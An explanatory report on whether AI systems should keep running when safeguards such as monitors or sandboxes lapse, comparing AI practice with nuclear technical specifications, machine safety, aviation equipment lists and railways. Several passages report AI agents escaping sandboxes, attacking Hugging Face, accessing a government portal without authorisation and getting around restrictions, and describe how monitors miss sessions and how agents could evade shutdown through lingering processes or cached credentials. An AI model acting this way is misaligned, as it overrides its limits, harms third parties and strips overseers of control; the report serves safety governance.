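# Running AI systems when safeguards have lapsed: continued operation or mandatory shutdown

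## What does it mean to run an AI system in a declared degraded condition?

An AI system runs in a declared degraded condition when one of the protections its approval depended on has stopped working, the operator has recorded this, and the system keeps running under rules written for that situation. The idea comes from older industries. A reactor's operating limits, for example, set out how long the plant may run with a given piece of safety equipment out of service. AI developers have begun to write similar rules, but theirs are far less complete.

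Suppose a software company's engineers use coding agents, which are programs built on a large language model. The agents write code, run commands and open files on their own for minutes or hours at a time. A second AI system, the monitor, reads what they do and passes anything suspicious to a person. If the monitor crashes while the agents are halfway through their tasks, and the repair may take an hour or a day, someone has to decide whether they keep working.

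Often nothing forces a developer to decide whether to keep running an AI system after a safeguard lapses. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applied hazard-analysis methods from other safety-critical industries to a generic AI developer, pieced together from public documents. Anthropic and OpenAI had both described monitors that review an agent's session after it has ended. Such a monitor doesn't block an agent's actions even when it is working properly, so if it fails, the agents keep running unless someone intervenes.

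### The terms, in the noon case

The monitor is a *safeguard*, a measure that lowers the risk of running an AI system. It is there to meet a *safety condition*, a stated requirement that must hold while the system runs. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives an example from OpenAI's practice, where monitoring covers every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. Our company's condition stops holding at noon, and the period until it holds again is a *lapse*, whatever the cause. The lapse becomes a *declared degraded condition* once the engineer on duty recognises the outage and logs or reports it, so that set rules apply.

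The company might instead have taken the monitor down itself, to upgrade it or because it slowed a customer's job, which is called *voluntary entry*. Machine safety treats this case separately from faults. ZVEI's *Fault tolerance in machine safety* (2019), a white paper from the German electrical manufacturers' association, excludes equipment that is off for maintenance or another planned reason from its definition of a fault. "Lapse" covers both faults and voluntary entry, since the agents run unmonitored either way.

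The company can now use *compensating measures*, temporary precautions that stand in for the missing safeguard. An engineer might approve each command, or the agents might lose permission to change the shared codebase. The company can also set a *time limit* on how long the agents may run this way before it must repair the monitor or stop them. If a rule requires the agents to stop at four o'clock and leaves the operator no choice, the stop is a *mandatory shutdown*.

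A stop ends in a *safe state*, chosen because little harm can arise in it. For a coding agent, reaching one takes more thought than killing the process. Carlucci and colleagues list the case of a kill command that interrupts a multi-step operation after the agent has deleted the old version of something but before it has written the new one. A sensible safe state might be a suspended session with its passwords revoked and its unfinished changes stored where no other program will use them. The EU's AI Act requires that high-risk systems can halt "in a safe state", but Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that the Act rarely specifies what counts as one.

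Finally, the *restart conditions* set out what the company must show before normal operation resumes. The obvious condition is that the monitor is back online, but the company might also want someone to read what the agents did during the gap. OpenAI went through a more extensive restart process in 2026, after it paused internal access to a model built for very long tasks because the model had been getting around its restrictions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company built new tests from the failures it had seen and added a monitor that follows a whole session, then replayed some of the earlier episodes against the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be minor and restored limited access. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found that rules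 on stopping AI almost entirely neglect the restart stage.

### What an AI service depends on, and how each condition lapses

A monitor crash is an easy lapse to picture because it happens at a specific time. Most of the conditions below can also fail while every component appears to be running.

- Monitoring. The monitor can crash, or it can stay up and miss things. Even a near-universal monitor, in Carlucci and colleagues' composite developer, misses a small share of sessions that engineers run on local or custom set-ups. It can also see an event and grade it too low, which happened at OpenAI in September 2026 according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report.
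- Isolation. A sandbox, a closed environment that limits what an agent can reach, lapses when someone misconfigures it or when the agent finds a way out. In the September case an agent in training reached a public chatbot through DNS, the service that turns web names into addresses, by a path that got around the network restrictions.
- Misuse filters. These are classifiers that block or divert dangerous requests, and they lapse when someone switches them off for a test or finds a way round them. The second kind invites argument. When the US government suspended foreign access to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, it pointed to a demonstrated bypass; Anthropic replied, as Perez recounts, that the bypass was narrow and already known.
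- Security of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The usual controls include limits on outgoing data and a rule that two or more people must approve access. One forgotten exception is enough for a lapse. Stopping the service does not cure this one, because a stolen copy runs elsewhere.
- Available human responders. A night shift with nobody on it is a lapse, and so is a queue that grows faster than people can read it. Presence alone may not be enough either: in the September case, Mediafax reports, a person began reviewing the alert three minutes after it came in, and the run stopped only some two and a half hours after the breach.
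- A working means of shutdown. Carlucci and colleagues describe several ways to lose it without noticing. An agent can leave behind child processes that survive when the parent dies, or hold a cached credential that still works after an administrator has withdrawn the permission. Other services may also have come to depend on the agent so heavily that nobody can safely turn it off.
- Evidence that still fits the current model. Developers increasingly talk of safety cases, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. If the company replaces the model, the old argument is about something else. Carlucci and colleagues call the effect a model swap discontinuity: the agents' behaviour changes overnight, while the monitor's settings still suit the previous model.

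Several of these lapses can happen at once. Carlucci and colleagues also describe a slow drift in which staff grant one more permission exception, retire an alert rule that never caught anything and leave the review process unchanged as the volume of code grows. Each step is reasonable on its own, but all of them respond to the same pressures, so the safeguards weaken together and no one could say exactly when the lapse began. This drift is a hypothesis that the researchers derived from how the parts depend on one another, and they had no operational data to confirm it.

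### Releasing a model and keeping one running

Deciding whether to release a newly capable model is different from deciding whether to keep a system running after a safeguard fails. The first decision has received most of the attention. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that developers' policies set conditions for halting development and deployment when protective measures are insufficient for the risk. In practice, these conditions usually come into play because the model has become more capable. When a safeguard fails in a running system, the protection weakens while the model stays the same.

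Inaction also has different effects in the two decisions, since it holds back an unreleased model but leaves a deployed one running during a lapse. A release team can take weeks over its tests, whereas an engineer whose monitor has just failed has minutes and does not yet know why it failed. Good release test results do not settle whether to keep the model running, because the tests are based on the assumption that the safeguards work and they miss some behavior. For example, OpenAI's pre-deployment evaluations did not capture some of the ways its long-running model behaved.

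An unreleased model may already be running, which blurs the distinction between holding back a release and stopping a system in operation. During training and testing, models execute code and sometimes reach real networks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes that developers should need structured safety documentation before *continuing* any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). This requirement would govern the continued operation of a model the public has never used. Holding back a release leaves open what happens to the copies in use inside the company.

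### Four possible responses

The operator can keep the system running unchanged, run it with limits, run it until a deadline, or stop it at once. Limits and a deadline are easy to combine. For example, the agents might work at half speed and only until four o'clock.

Continuing to run the system unchanged is the hardest option to defend. It makes sense if a backup fully replaces the lost safeguard, but then the safety condition may not have lapsed at all. Otherwise, running unchanged implies that the condition was unnecessary, which operators should establish before the safeguard lapses.

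Carlucci and colleagues come closest to listing the constraints under which a degraded AI system could keep running, though they set no time limit in hours for any of them. If the agents act faster than the oversight can follow, the developer should slow them or hold back their output until the oversight catches up. If the model has outgrown its safeguards, the developer should upgrade the safeguards or confine the model to what they can still cover. A task outside the range for which the developer has validated the system should halt or continue under closer supervision. The strictest constraint is that a developer who has lost the ability to turn the system off must restore that ability before the system takes any further safety-relevant action.

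ZVEI does offer a number, and the reasoning behind it is worth following. The white paper deals with machines that have two independent channels for the same safety function, say two circuits that can each stop a press. When one channel fails by chance, the other still works, and the risk creeps up only because the second might fail too. Write R₀ for the risk that remains when everything works, R₁ for the risk in the degraded condition and R_max for the most risk that is acceptable. Degraded running is permissible only while

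R₀ < R₁ ≤ R_max.

A machine that only just meets the limit in normal operation cannot run degraded, so the manufacturer has to build in a reserve beforehand. With that reserve, ZVEI allows up to a week of degraded running. A second fault ends the allowance at once, and the operator cannot use the week again without a repair in between. Degraded running can also continue without a fixed deadline if people compensate for the fault with extra precautions, or if the machine does so with another safety function, such as moving only at creeping speed.

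In the noon case, if the monitor was the only thing between the agents and the company's live systems, there was a single channel, and ZVEI holds that such a system generally cannot keep running safely after a fault. If a sound sandbox and a human review of all code remain, they provide something like a second channel. But ZVEI tolerates only random hardware failures. Design errors, and causes that could disable both channels together, always require a stop, and anyone who claims the failure was random must show it. A crashed AI monitor will seldom pass that test, because the likely cause is software, perhaps a faulty update that also affected the sandbox, and in the worst case an agent brought the monitor down.

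The week also looks far too long. It assumes that a second part is unlikely to wear out within days, but a capable agent may exploit a gap much sooner. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports a test in which OpenAI replayed the July 2026 incident, when its agents broke out of a sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In the replay, the new monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape. That was more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems, so they took more than a day to get from escape to breach. One incident is not enough to set a time limit, but it suggests that the limit should be measured in hours. Nobody outside the developers can yet estimate R₀ or R₁ for an AI system; Carlucci and colleagues declined to estimate likelihoods because the operational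 data are not public.

Engineers build some of these responses into the system in advance. A fail-safe design puts the system in a safe state when a safeguard fails. In machinery, this usually means cutting the power. For a coding agent, the equivalent is a runtime that executes commands only while it receives a live signal from the monitor. A fail-operational design keeps the system working after a fault, either because a spare takes over or because the system drops to a reduced mode that is still safe. At noon, such a design would have a second monitor on separate servers pick up the agents' sessions within seconds.

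### Why declaration matters

A time limit on running in a degraded condition cannot start until the lapse is declared. Until then, no one has to add a precaution or tell anybody, and the agents go on as if the monitor were there. To guard against this, ZVEI's scheme has the machine show a yellow warning light. Where continued running depends on people taking extra precautions, the operator must also acknowledge the change promptly. If the operator does not do so within the set period, the machine goes to a safe state such as standstill, whereas in the noon case the default is to keep running.

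Harsh rules can discourage people from declaring a degraded condition. ZVEI argues for allowing degraded operation partly because people have a motive to tamper with safety equipment when every detected fault halts production. An engineer who knows that logging the outage will stop several hundred tasks has a similar motive to log it late. Lenient rules also carry a risk, because a degraded condition that people declare every week soon becomes the normal way to work. That is presumably why ZVEI insists that it must never serve as a regular operating mode.

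Someone must also have the power to act on a declaration. In the public documents they studied, Carlucci and colleagues found a named officer who could widen a model's deployment before a full audit, but no named officer who could narrow it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) has since partly filled that gap with a rule that the company's safety, security and research teams should pause an activity if they cannot clear a top-priority alert within 30 minutes.

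Even a willing operator can declare a degraded condition only after noticing it. Mediafax reports that an OpenAI agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal on 18 June 2026. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August, in a review of its models' activity. If a rule had given the company one hour from declaration, that hour would have started 54 days late.

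## How do nuclear plants decide between running on and shutting down?

Every US power reactor's operating licence has an appendix called the technical specifications. It lists the safety equipment that must work while the reactor runs, what operators must do when an item fails, and how many hours they have before they must shut down. Federal regulation requires this appendix, as Lochbaum notes in *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #5* (2013). Because the rules are written in advance, operators don't have to make up a policy when something fails. Airlines use similar lists for aircraft that fly with broken equipment.

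### Shut down, or do what the licence allows

The regulation behind the appendix is section 50.36 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Its July 2026 wording appears in *§ 50.36 Technical specifications* on eCFR, the government's online edition of its rules. The regulation centers on the *limiting condition for operation* (LCO), the lowest capability or performance of equipment at which the plant can run safely. When a reactor does not meet an LCO, the operator must either shut it down or follow a remedial action that the technical specifications permit, until the reactor meets the LCO again. So a plant may keep running in a degraded condition only if engineers worked out the terms in advance and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator, approved them.

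Operators have no choice but to shut down a reactor that exceeds a *safety limit*. Each limit caps a variable such as coolant pressure, because the barriers that contain the radioactivity may fail above it. *Standard Technical Specifications Westinghouse Plants*, an NRC template that the agency encourages plants to adopt, gives a typical pressure limit of 2,735 pounds per square inch. If a running reactor exceeds that limit, the crew has one hour to bring the pressure back within it and shut the reactor down. The operator must then review the cause and wait for the NRC, which doesn't lose money while the plant is idle, to authorize a restart.

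The regulation also requires an LCO for instruments that detect a serious weakening of the coolant system's boundary, anything that the accident analysis takes as a starting assumption, the main equipment for limiting an accident, and anything that experience or risk analysis has shown to matter for public safety. An AI developer could apply a similar test to its safety case. Every safeguard that the argument for running the system depends on would need a stated condition and a rule for what to do when that condition isn't met.

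### One diesel generator out of service

A reactor needs electricity to cool its fuel even after it has shut down. The power normally comes from the grid, and diesel generators take over if the grid fails. NRC's *AC Sources* (2001), which explains the power requirements for another make of reactor, gives the underlying assumption that the plant must keep one set of power sources working even if it loses the whole grid supply and then suffers the worst single failure. Two diesels meet that test because either can supply the power if the other fails. If one is already dismantled for repair, the plant can still run normally, but it has lost its margin, because losing the grid and the remaining diesel would leave it with neither grid nor diesel power.

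The template's entry on power sources requires two grid connections and two diesel generators. Within an hour of discovering that one diesel is out, and every eight hours after that, the crew must check that the grid connections are available and correctly lined up. The crew must also look for other equipment outages that make the loss of the diesel more serious. For example, the broken diesel may supply backup power to one of two cooling pumps while the other pump is out for repair. Four hours after discovering this, the crew must treat the first pump as out of service too, which triggers stricter entries.

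When one diesel has a fault, the operator must, within about 24 hours (each plant sets its own figure), either establish that the other diesel does not share the fault or start it to prove that it runs. Under the nuclear template, the plant can keep running during this check, whereas ZVEI's scheme for machines would require a stop.

The crew has 72 hours to finish the repair, a limit the NRC calls the *completion time*. If they miss it, the reactor must be in hot standby within 6 hours of the deadline and in hot shutdown within 12. The plant therefore has at most 84 hours from discovery to reach hot shutdown, unless it has adopted the risk-based alternative described below.

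The limits tighten as fewer power sources remain.

| Out of service | Time to restore before shutdown begins |
|---|---|
| One grid connection | 72 hours |
| One diesel | 72 hours |
| Both grid connections | 24 hours to restore one |
| One grid connection and one diesel | 12 hours to restore either |
| Both diesels | 2 hours to restore one |
| Three or more of the four sources | None; the default shutdown applies at once |

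On this scale, losing both diesels is much worse than losing both grid connections, presumably because a plant without diesels depends entirely on a grid it doesn't control. Supporting parts can be out of service for longer. The template allows up to 30 days for a protective barrier, but only while at least one set of the equipment it protects still works and has functioning barriers, and the operator assesses and manages the risk.

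A reactor that is already running can keep running for up to three days while a backup diesel generator is repaired, but a reactor that is shut down with the same fault generally has to stay shut down. For many systems, the operator may move to a higher operating mode with equipment out of service after a risk assessment, but NRC (2015) lists AC power among the systems for which the template does not allow this. The distinction is easy to apply to AI: a company whose monitor has failed could let agents finish the tasks they have begun, under review, while refusing to launch new ones.

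### Failures that allow less time, or more

The 72-hour limit suits a backup that the plant will probably not need this week, but the template has different rules for a monitor in constant use. During refuelling, when workers move fuel in and out of an open reactor, it requires two neutron monitors to detect the start of an unwanted chain reaction. If one fails, the crew must immediately suspend fuel movements and anything else that would bring the core closer to a chain reaction. They may still move a component to a safe position, or move whatever is in the way of repairing the monitor. If both fail, the crew must immediately start restoring one and check every 12 hours that the coolant contains enough boron, which absorbs neutrons.

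This example is closer to the noon case than the diesel is. The rule allows no continued work, yet it doesn't leave a fuel assembly hanging from a crane. An agent that has deleted the old file but not yet written the new one presents roughly the same problem.

Operators get more time when measurements no longer match the predictions behind the safety analysis. The measured reactivity of the core, its tendency to sustain a chain reaction, must stay within 1% of the value that the designers predicted. It can drift outside that range even if no component has broken. When it does, the operator has seven days to re-examine the core design and the safety analysis, decide whether continued operation is acceptable and set suitable restrictions. If the operator misses that deadline, the reactor must be in hot standby within the next six hours. AI developers have no similarly precise threshold for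 judging when a model no longer matches its safety case.

### Looking for failures that nobody has noticed

The time limits start when a fault is discovered, so if a diesel generator broke three weeks ago, the plant still has the full 72 hours from the day someone notices. The 54-day gap in the Australian portal case shows the same weakness. Nuclear operators reduce it with scheduled tests. The template has them start each diesel about every 31 days and run it under load for at least an hour. About twice a year, they also have to show that it reaches working voltage within ten seconds. Plants may set their own intervals under an approved programme.

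A failed test counts as a failure to meet the limiting condition for operation. A missed test also counts, but only after a grace period of 24 hours or one test interval, whichever is longer. The operator may use the grace period only with good reason to expect a pass, and must evaluate and manage the risk if the delay exceeds 24 hours.

A fault that occurs at random between monthly tests, and gives no other sign, will go undetected for about two weeks on average, but regular testing limits how long it can stay hidden. The equivalent for an AI monitor would be to feed it a session of known bad behaviour at set intervals and declare a lapse whenever it fails to raise the alarm.

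### The default shutdown

No list covers everything. LCO 3.0.3 is the template's catch-all, and it applies when the crew has not completed a required action in time, when the specifications contain no action for the situation, or when an entry sends the crew there directly, as it does after the loss of three power sources. The sequence, counted from the moment the plant enters it, is:

- within 1 hour, begin the shutdown;
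- within 7 hours, reach hot standby, with the chain reaction stopped but the coolant still above about 350°F;
- within 13 hours, reach hot shutdown, with the coolant between about 350°F and 200°F;
- within 37 hours, reach cold shutdown, at or below 200°F.

The crew may stop the shutdown if it fixes the problem along the way. NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications* web page shows that each template has a companion volume, the Bases, in which the NRC explains its reasoning. According to the Bases, the first hour gives the operators time to prepare and to coordinate the loss of generation with grid operators. The later hours let the plant cool slowly enough to avoid damaging the metal or causing an upset that would require the safety systems that may be unavailable.

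The Technical Specifications Task Force, a joint body of reactor owners, objects that the one-hour limit applies regardless of how much the fault matters for safety. It has proposed a longer delay during which the operator would assess and manage the risk. The NRC's *Summary of November 13, 2024, Public Meeting with the TSTF* records that the NRC and the task force were still working through scenarios for a third draft. The objection has some force, since a trivial gap in the paperwork can trigger the same shutdown as a serious failure. But the default shutdown rule exists for situations that nobody foresaw, when a quick risk estimate is least reliable.

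The right safe state depends on which safeguard has been lost, and a colder reactor isn't always safer. Earlier versions of the diesel entry required the plant to go to cold shutdown. Schrader, Browning and colleagues, writing to the NRC for the reactor owners, supported changing these end points for Westinghouse plants, and the current entry stops at hot shutdown. In hot shutdown, the plant can still remove heat with steam-driven equipment. Cold shutdown depends more on electric pumps, which is a drawback when the plant is short of emergency power.

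### Taking equipment out of service on purpose

Nuclear plants routinely disable safety equipment on purpose, for example to change a diesel's oil or test a valve. The Bases apply the same completion times whether equipment is disabled deliberately or breaks down. They allow operators to disable it for testing, preventive maintenance, repair or investigating a problem, provided the work does not compromise safety, but not for operational convenience. If the planned work would also disable redundant equipment, the operator should find another way to do it, and may not routinely use the hours allowed by LCO 3.0.3 to have both sets out at once.

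In the noon case, this would allow the company to take its monitor down for an upgrade, within the time limit, but not to speed up a customer's job. At a nuclear plant, maintenance during operation is a legitimate reason to take equipment out of service, but it also shortens the next outage, which is worth a good deal to the owner. The Bases give no test for separating the two motives, so another federal rule, the maintenance rule, requires operators to assess and manage the added risk before they begin maintenance, whatever their motive.

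Some special tests need an exemption from the normal limits. The template provides these through named test exceptions, which relax only the requirements they specify. At Chernobyl in 1986, by contrast, operators ran a test with several protections disabled.

### Setting the time limit from risk

The 72-hour limit for a diesel generator dates from NRC guidance of 1974 and rests more on engineering judgement than on calculation. Since then, plants have built *probabilistic risk assessments*, models that combine the failure rates of thousands of components to estimate how often the reactor core would be damaged. These estimates draw on counts of past events. For example, one NRC analysis of shutdowns with degraded equipment used 39 losses of feedwater in 66 plant-years, or about 0.6 per plant per year.

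With such a model the operator can ask how much risk a given outage adds. Write F₀ for the normal frequency of core damage, F₁ for the frequency with the equipment out, and T for the duration in years. The added probability of core damage is then

added risk = (F₁ − F₀) × T.

Say the normal frequency is 1 in 100,000 a year and rises to 5 in 100,000 with the equipment out. The difference is 4 in 100,000 a year. If the operator may add at most 1 in 100,000 over the whole outage, the longest permissible outage is

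T = (1/100,000) ÷ (4/100,000 per year) = 0.25 years, or about 91 days.

That cap comes from NEI 06-09, a guidance document from the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute. The NRC accepted the document in 2007, and it allows plants with an approved programme to calculate a *risk-informed completion time* in place of the fixed one. A separate, tighter cap limits the added chance of a large early release of radioactivity to 1 in a million. No calculated limit may exceed 30 days, so the operator in the example gets 30 days, which use up about a third of the permitted risk.

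The same guidance requires the operator to take compensating measures, such as protecting the surviving equipment from other work, well before the deadline. These must be in place by the time the added risk reaches 1 in a million, which happens on the tenth day in the example. Operating for three days, the fixed limit for a diesel, would have added about 1 in 3 million.

If something else breaks, the operator must recalculate how long the allowance will last. Suppose another failure on day 10 raises the damage frequency to 5 in 10,000 a year. The first ten days have used about 11% of the allowance, and the rest will last six to seven days at the new rate. The guidance also bars operators from voluntarily entering, even briefly, any configuration with a damage frequency of 1 in 1,000 a year or more. If two diesels fail, the template has no risk-informed alternative, and the limit stays at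 two hours.

The 30-day backstop exists because the calculation may be wrong. A model can leave out a cause of failure, or treat two failures as independent when one fault could cause both. The NRC has also had doubts about how the programme worked in practice. In November 2016, according to NRC correspondence with the industry, its staff suspended approval of the standard form for adopting the programme, and they later drafted a revision. A subsequent NRC text requires each calculation to cover specified hazards, such as fires and internal floods, and requires plants to get NRC approval before changing how they assess them.

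The trend is towards more use of such models. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes a July 2026 proposal that would, among other changes, let operators use risk results to decide which plant changes need the regulator's prior approval. The final rule is expected on 26 February 2027, according to Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

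An AI developer could write down the same formula today but would lack the figures to fill it in. The structure is still useful because it ties the time limit to how much the lapse raises the danger, counts a second failure against the same allowance, and caps the calculated time limit at a fixed maximum.

### Leaving the rules behind

Sometimes the required action would be unwise. A plant may be an hour from finishing a repair when the time allowed for it runs out, and a shutdown would disturb the reactor for little benefit. The operator can then ask the NRC for a *notice of enforcement discretion*, a decision not to enforce a particular requirement for a short, stated period. The operator must explain the cause, propose compensating measures and show that continuing to run will pose no more radiological risk than obeying the rule. It can first make the request by telephone but must then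 put it in writing.

Even with the notice, the operator is violating its licence, and the NRC can still punish any mistakes that brought the plant to that point. This seems a sensible way to handle hard cases, because the exception comes from outside the company, covers one event, and leaves a record that others can criticise.

An emergency may not leave time for a telephone call. Section 50.54(x) of the same federal code lets an operator depart from the licence when public safety needs immediate action and no permitted action that would give adequate or equivalent protection is immediately apparent. At least a licensed senior operator must approve the step first, and the plant must tell the NRC as soon as practical and within an hour. The clause does not let an owner depart from the licence just to keep selling electricity.

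### Davis-Besse

The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio showed how much this system depends on knowing the true condition of the equipment. In early 2001 inspectors at another plant, Oconee in South Carolina, found dangerous cracks in the nozzles that carry the control rods through the lid of the reactor vessel. If a nozzle broke off, coolant would pour out of the reactor. In August the NRC asked the operators of the most susceptible reactors to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year or justify a delay.

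FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to keep the plant running until its refuelling outage at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order that would have forced a shutdown by 31 December. After meetings with the company, the agency did not issue the order, and the two sides agreed on a shutdown on 16 February 2002, 47 days after the proposed date. FirstEnergy promised compensating measures for the interval. It lowered the coolant temperature at the vessel head, kept backup safety systems available and assigned an operator to a critical step in the response to a leak.

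The plant shut down in February as agreed, and the inspection found cracked nozzles. In March, while repairing one of them, workers discovered a cavity about the size of a pineapple in the vessel head beside it. Coolant, which contains boric acid, had seeped through the cracks for years and eaten away the steel. At the bottom of the cavity, only a stainless-steel lining well under half an inch thick held back the pressure, and it was not designed to do so.

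The technical specifications allowed no leakage through the reactor's pressure boundary. If the operators had confirmed the leak, they would have had to shut down within hours. The plant had stopped meeting this safety condition long before, but nobody had declared it, so people argued over dates as if the problem were only a possibility. The compensating measures were designed for a possible nozzle break and did not address the hole that already existed.

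In a May 2004 report, the US General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, found that the NRC should have identified or prevented the corrosion. Inspectors had known of boric acid deposits and other symptoms without recognising what they meant, and the NRC had believed that the company's maintenance was better than it was. The GAO criticised the NRC's handling of the delayed shutdown more harshly. The NRC had no guidance written for deciding whether a plant should shut down, so it used guidance meant for licence changes, did not always follow it and mostly failed to document how it had applied it. The risk estimate behind the decision was flawed and too low, but still exceeded the levels that the NRC generally accepted.

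The NRC later estimated that the added probability of core damage over the year before the shutdown was about 6 in 1,000, which is 600 times the cap in the worked example above. The inputs were at fault more than the formula, because multiplying the risk of a few cracked nozzles by 47 days did not reflect the plant's actual condition.

The NRC's inspector general concluded in December 2002 that the agency had chosen the shutdown date in large part to limit the financial cost to FirstEnergy. He also criticised the agency for in effect demanding absolute proof of a safety problem before it would close a plant, when the standard was whether the agency still had reasonable assurance that the plant was safe. Under that standard, doubt about the vessel head would have counted in favour of stopping. The plant stayed shut for two years, until the NRC permitted a restart in March 2004.

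The GAO recommended that the NRC write specific guidance and a well-defined process for deciding when to shut a plant down. The NRC disagreed, saying its existing guidance was sufficient.

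## What do aviation, railways and process plants allow with safety equipment out of service?

A reactor's technical specifications list the equipment that has to work. In aviation, everything installed on an aircraft has to work before take-off, except for the items on a list that the regulator has approved. When safety equipment is out of service, railways mostly slow the train down, and process plants use a person or another device in place of the missing protection.

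### The list of what may be broken

Section 91.213 of Title 14 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, *Inoperative instruments and equipment*, forbids take-off with broken equipment unless the aircraft has an approved *minimum equipment list* and the operator follows its conditions. Some small aircraft may fly without a list if a pilot or mechanic judges the fault harmless. Section 121.628 applies the same ban to airlines, which have used such lists since 1953.

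Any item that affects airworthiness must work if it is not on the list. Wings and engines, for example, are not listed, so an aircraft cannot take off without them. Section 91.213 also bars some items from the list, such as equipment essential for safe operation in all conditions. This default is safer than the nuclear one because forgetting to list an item grounds the aircraft, whereas a component left out of a reactor's specifications has no deadline of its own. An AI developer could likewise list the lapses it can tolerate and stop for all others, so it would not have to foresee every way a safeguard can fail.

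The manufacturer proposes a *master list* for each type of aircraft, usually during certification, and a board of specialists at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, develops the final version. Each airline then writes its own list from the master. The FAA's guidance circular *Development and Use of an Operator’s MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023) explains that the airline's list may be stricter than the master but never looser, and that an FAA inspector must approve it and every later change. The airline must also replace the master's general phrases with specific ones. For example, where the master allows a distance-measuring instrument to be out of service "as required" by regulation, the airline might write that the aircraft must stay below 24,000 feet.

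The lists are based on the idea that no flight needs everything on board. An aircraft that will not meet icing conditions can do without its de-icing equipment, and one that will not fly at night can do without a landing light. Anyone who wants to add an item has to tell the FAA what takes over its function, how its loss affects the crew's workload, and what the next most critical failure would be. An AI developer could answer the last question without failure statistics. It would have to work out, before the monitor crashed, which further failure would be worst.

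### Deadlines and who may extend them

Each item on the list belongs to a category that fixes the longest time it may stay broken:

- Category A: the interval written beside the item, which may be a number of days, flights or hours.
- Category B: 3 calendar days.
- Category C: 10 calendar days.
- Category D: 120 calendar days.

The day someone records the fault does not count toward the time allowed for repair. If a mechanic logs a category B item at 10 a.m. on 26 January, the three days start at midnight and end with 29 January, so the aircraft can stay in service for almost 86 hours after the entry. As at a nuclear plant, an unrecorded fault uses up none of the allowed time.

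Postponing a repair in this way is called a *deferral*. The list may require a maintenance procedure before the aircraft flies, such as locking a faulty valve shut. It may also require an operating procedure, which changes how the crew plans or flies. For example, if a satellite navigation unit is out, the flight plan might revert to established airways. Equipment that works only some of the time, or drifts outside its approved limits, counts as broken. Under a similar definition, an AI developer could not keep counting a monitor as working just because it catches most of what it should.

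An airline may extend a category B or C repair deadline once on its own authority, by no more than the original interval, and should tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) within 24 hours. Any further extension needs the FAA's agreement, as does any extension for category A or D. The FAA can withdraw an airline's authority to extend deadlines if the airline abuses it. Airline supervisors are also supposed to review how many deferrals each aircraft has accumulated, why each repair is late and when it will be done.

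The guidance is much less detailed on combinations of faults. Under it, staff are expected to know that several deferred items can affect one another and to consider what else might fail on the way, but it has no equivalent of the nuclear calculation in which a second failure shortens the time remaining.

These rules apply only until the pilot applies power for take-off. If something fails while the aircraft is taxiing, the crew must have it repaired or complete the deferral before taking off, and if the procedure requires a mechanic's inspection, they must wait for it. In the air, the crew cannot stop for repairs, so they follow the flight manual and its checklists instead of the list. The airline must then deal with the fault before the next take-off.

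### Spanair flight 5022

On 20 August 2008 the crew of Spanair flight 5022, a McDonnell Douglas MD-82 bound from Madrid to Gran Canaria, taxied out, noticed that the outside air temperature probe was reading far too high, and returned to the stand. The probe's heater, which prevents icing in flight, should be off on the ground, but mechanics found it running. The airline's minimum equipment list allowed flight without the heater if no icing was expected. The mechanics cut the heater's power, deferred the repair and released the aircraft.

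The pilots then failed to extend the flaps and slats, the wing surfaces that provide extra lift at low speed. The MD-82 has a warning that should sound if the pilots try to take off like this, but it did not sound. The aircraft stalled just after leaving the ground and crashed, killing 154 of the 172 people on board.

Spain's civil aviation accident commission, the CIAIAC, found in its 2011 final report that the crew lost control because the aircraft stalled with its flaps and slats retracted. The crew had made mistakes with the checklists that should have caught the omission, they had no warning, and once airborne they did not recognise the stall. The commission also examined a relay that tells several systems, including the probe heater and the take-off warning, whether the aircraft is on the ground. If that relay wrongly indicated flight, the heater would run on the ground and the warning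 would stay off. The relay is therefore a plausible link between the two faults, but the commission could not establish for certain why the warning failed.

The list's entry covered a heater that does not work. This heater worked at the wrong time, which was a symptom of another fault, and cutting its power removed the symptom. A minimum equipment list is a poor tool for diagnosis because it shows what the aircraft can do without, not why a part misbehaved. An engineer at the software company could easily make the same mistake at noon. If some of the agents' log entries stop arriving, the engineer might reasonably decide that the company can do without the logs for a day. But the service that lost them may also feed the monitor, which would then be checking incomplete sessions and finding nothing wrong.

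Testing might have revealed that the take-off warning was not working. After a similar MD-82 crash in Detroit in 1987, the manufacturer had recommended that crews test the warning before every flight, but Spanair's procedures called for the test less often. A few months after the Madrid crash, European regulators made the test compulsory before every flight.

### Trains that lose their automatic protection

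Positive train control (PTC) brakes a train automatically to prevent collisions, derailments from excessive speed, entry into work zones, and movement through a switch left in the wrong position. Such systems cover nearly 59,000 route miles of the US network, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control Systems* (2024). If a system fails on a moving train, *PTC system use and failures*, section 236.1029 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations, allows the train to continue at a limited speed, which depends on which older signalling still works and what the train carries.

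| Signalling still in place | Train | Top speed |
|---|---|---|
| No block signals | Carrying cargo that is poisonous to inhale | 30 mph |
| No block signals | Any other | 40 mph |
| Block signals, which keep trains in separate sections of track | Passenger | 59 mph |
| Block signals | Freight with cargo that is poisonous to inhale | 40 mph |
| Block signals | Other freight | 49 mph |
| Signals in the cab, with automatic train control | Any | 79 mph |

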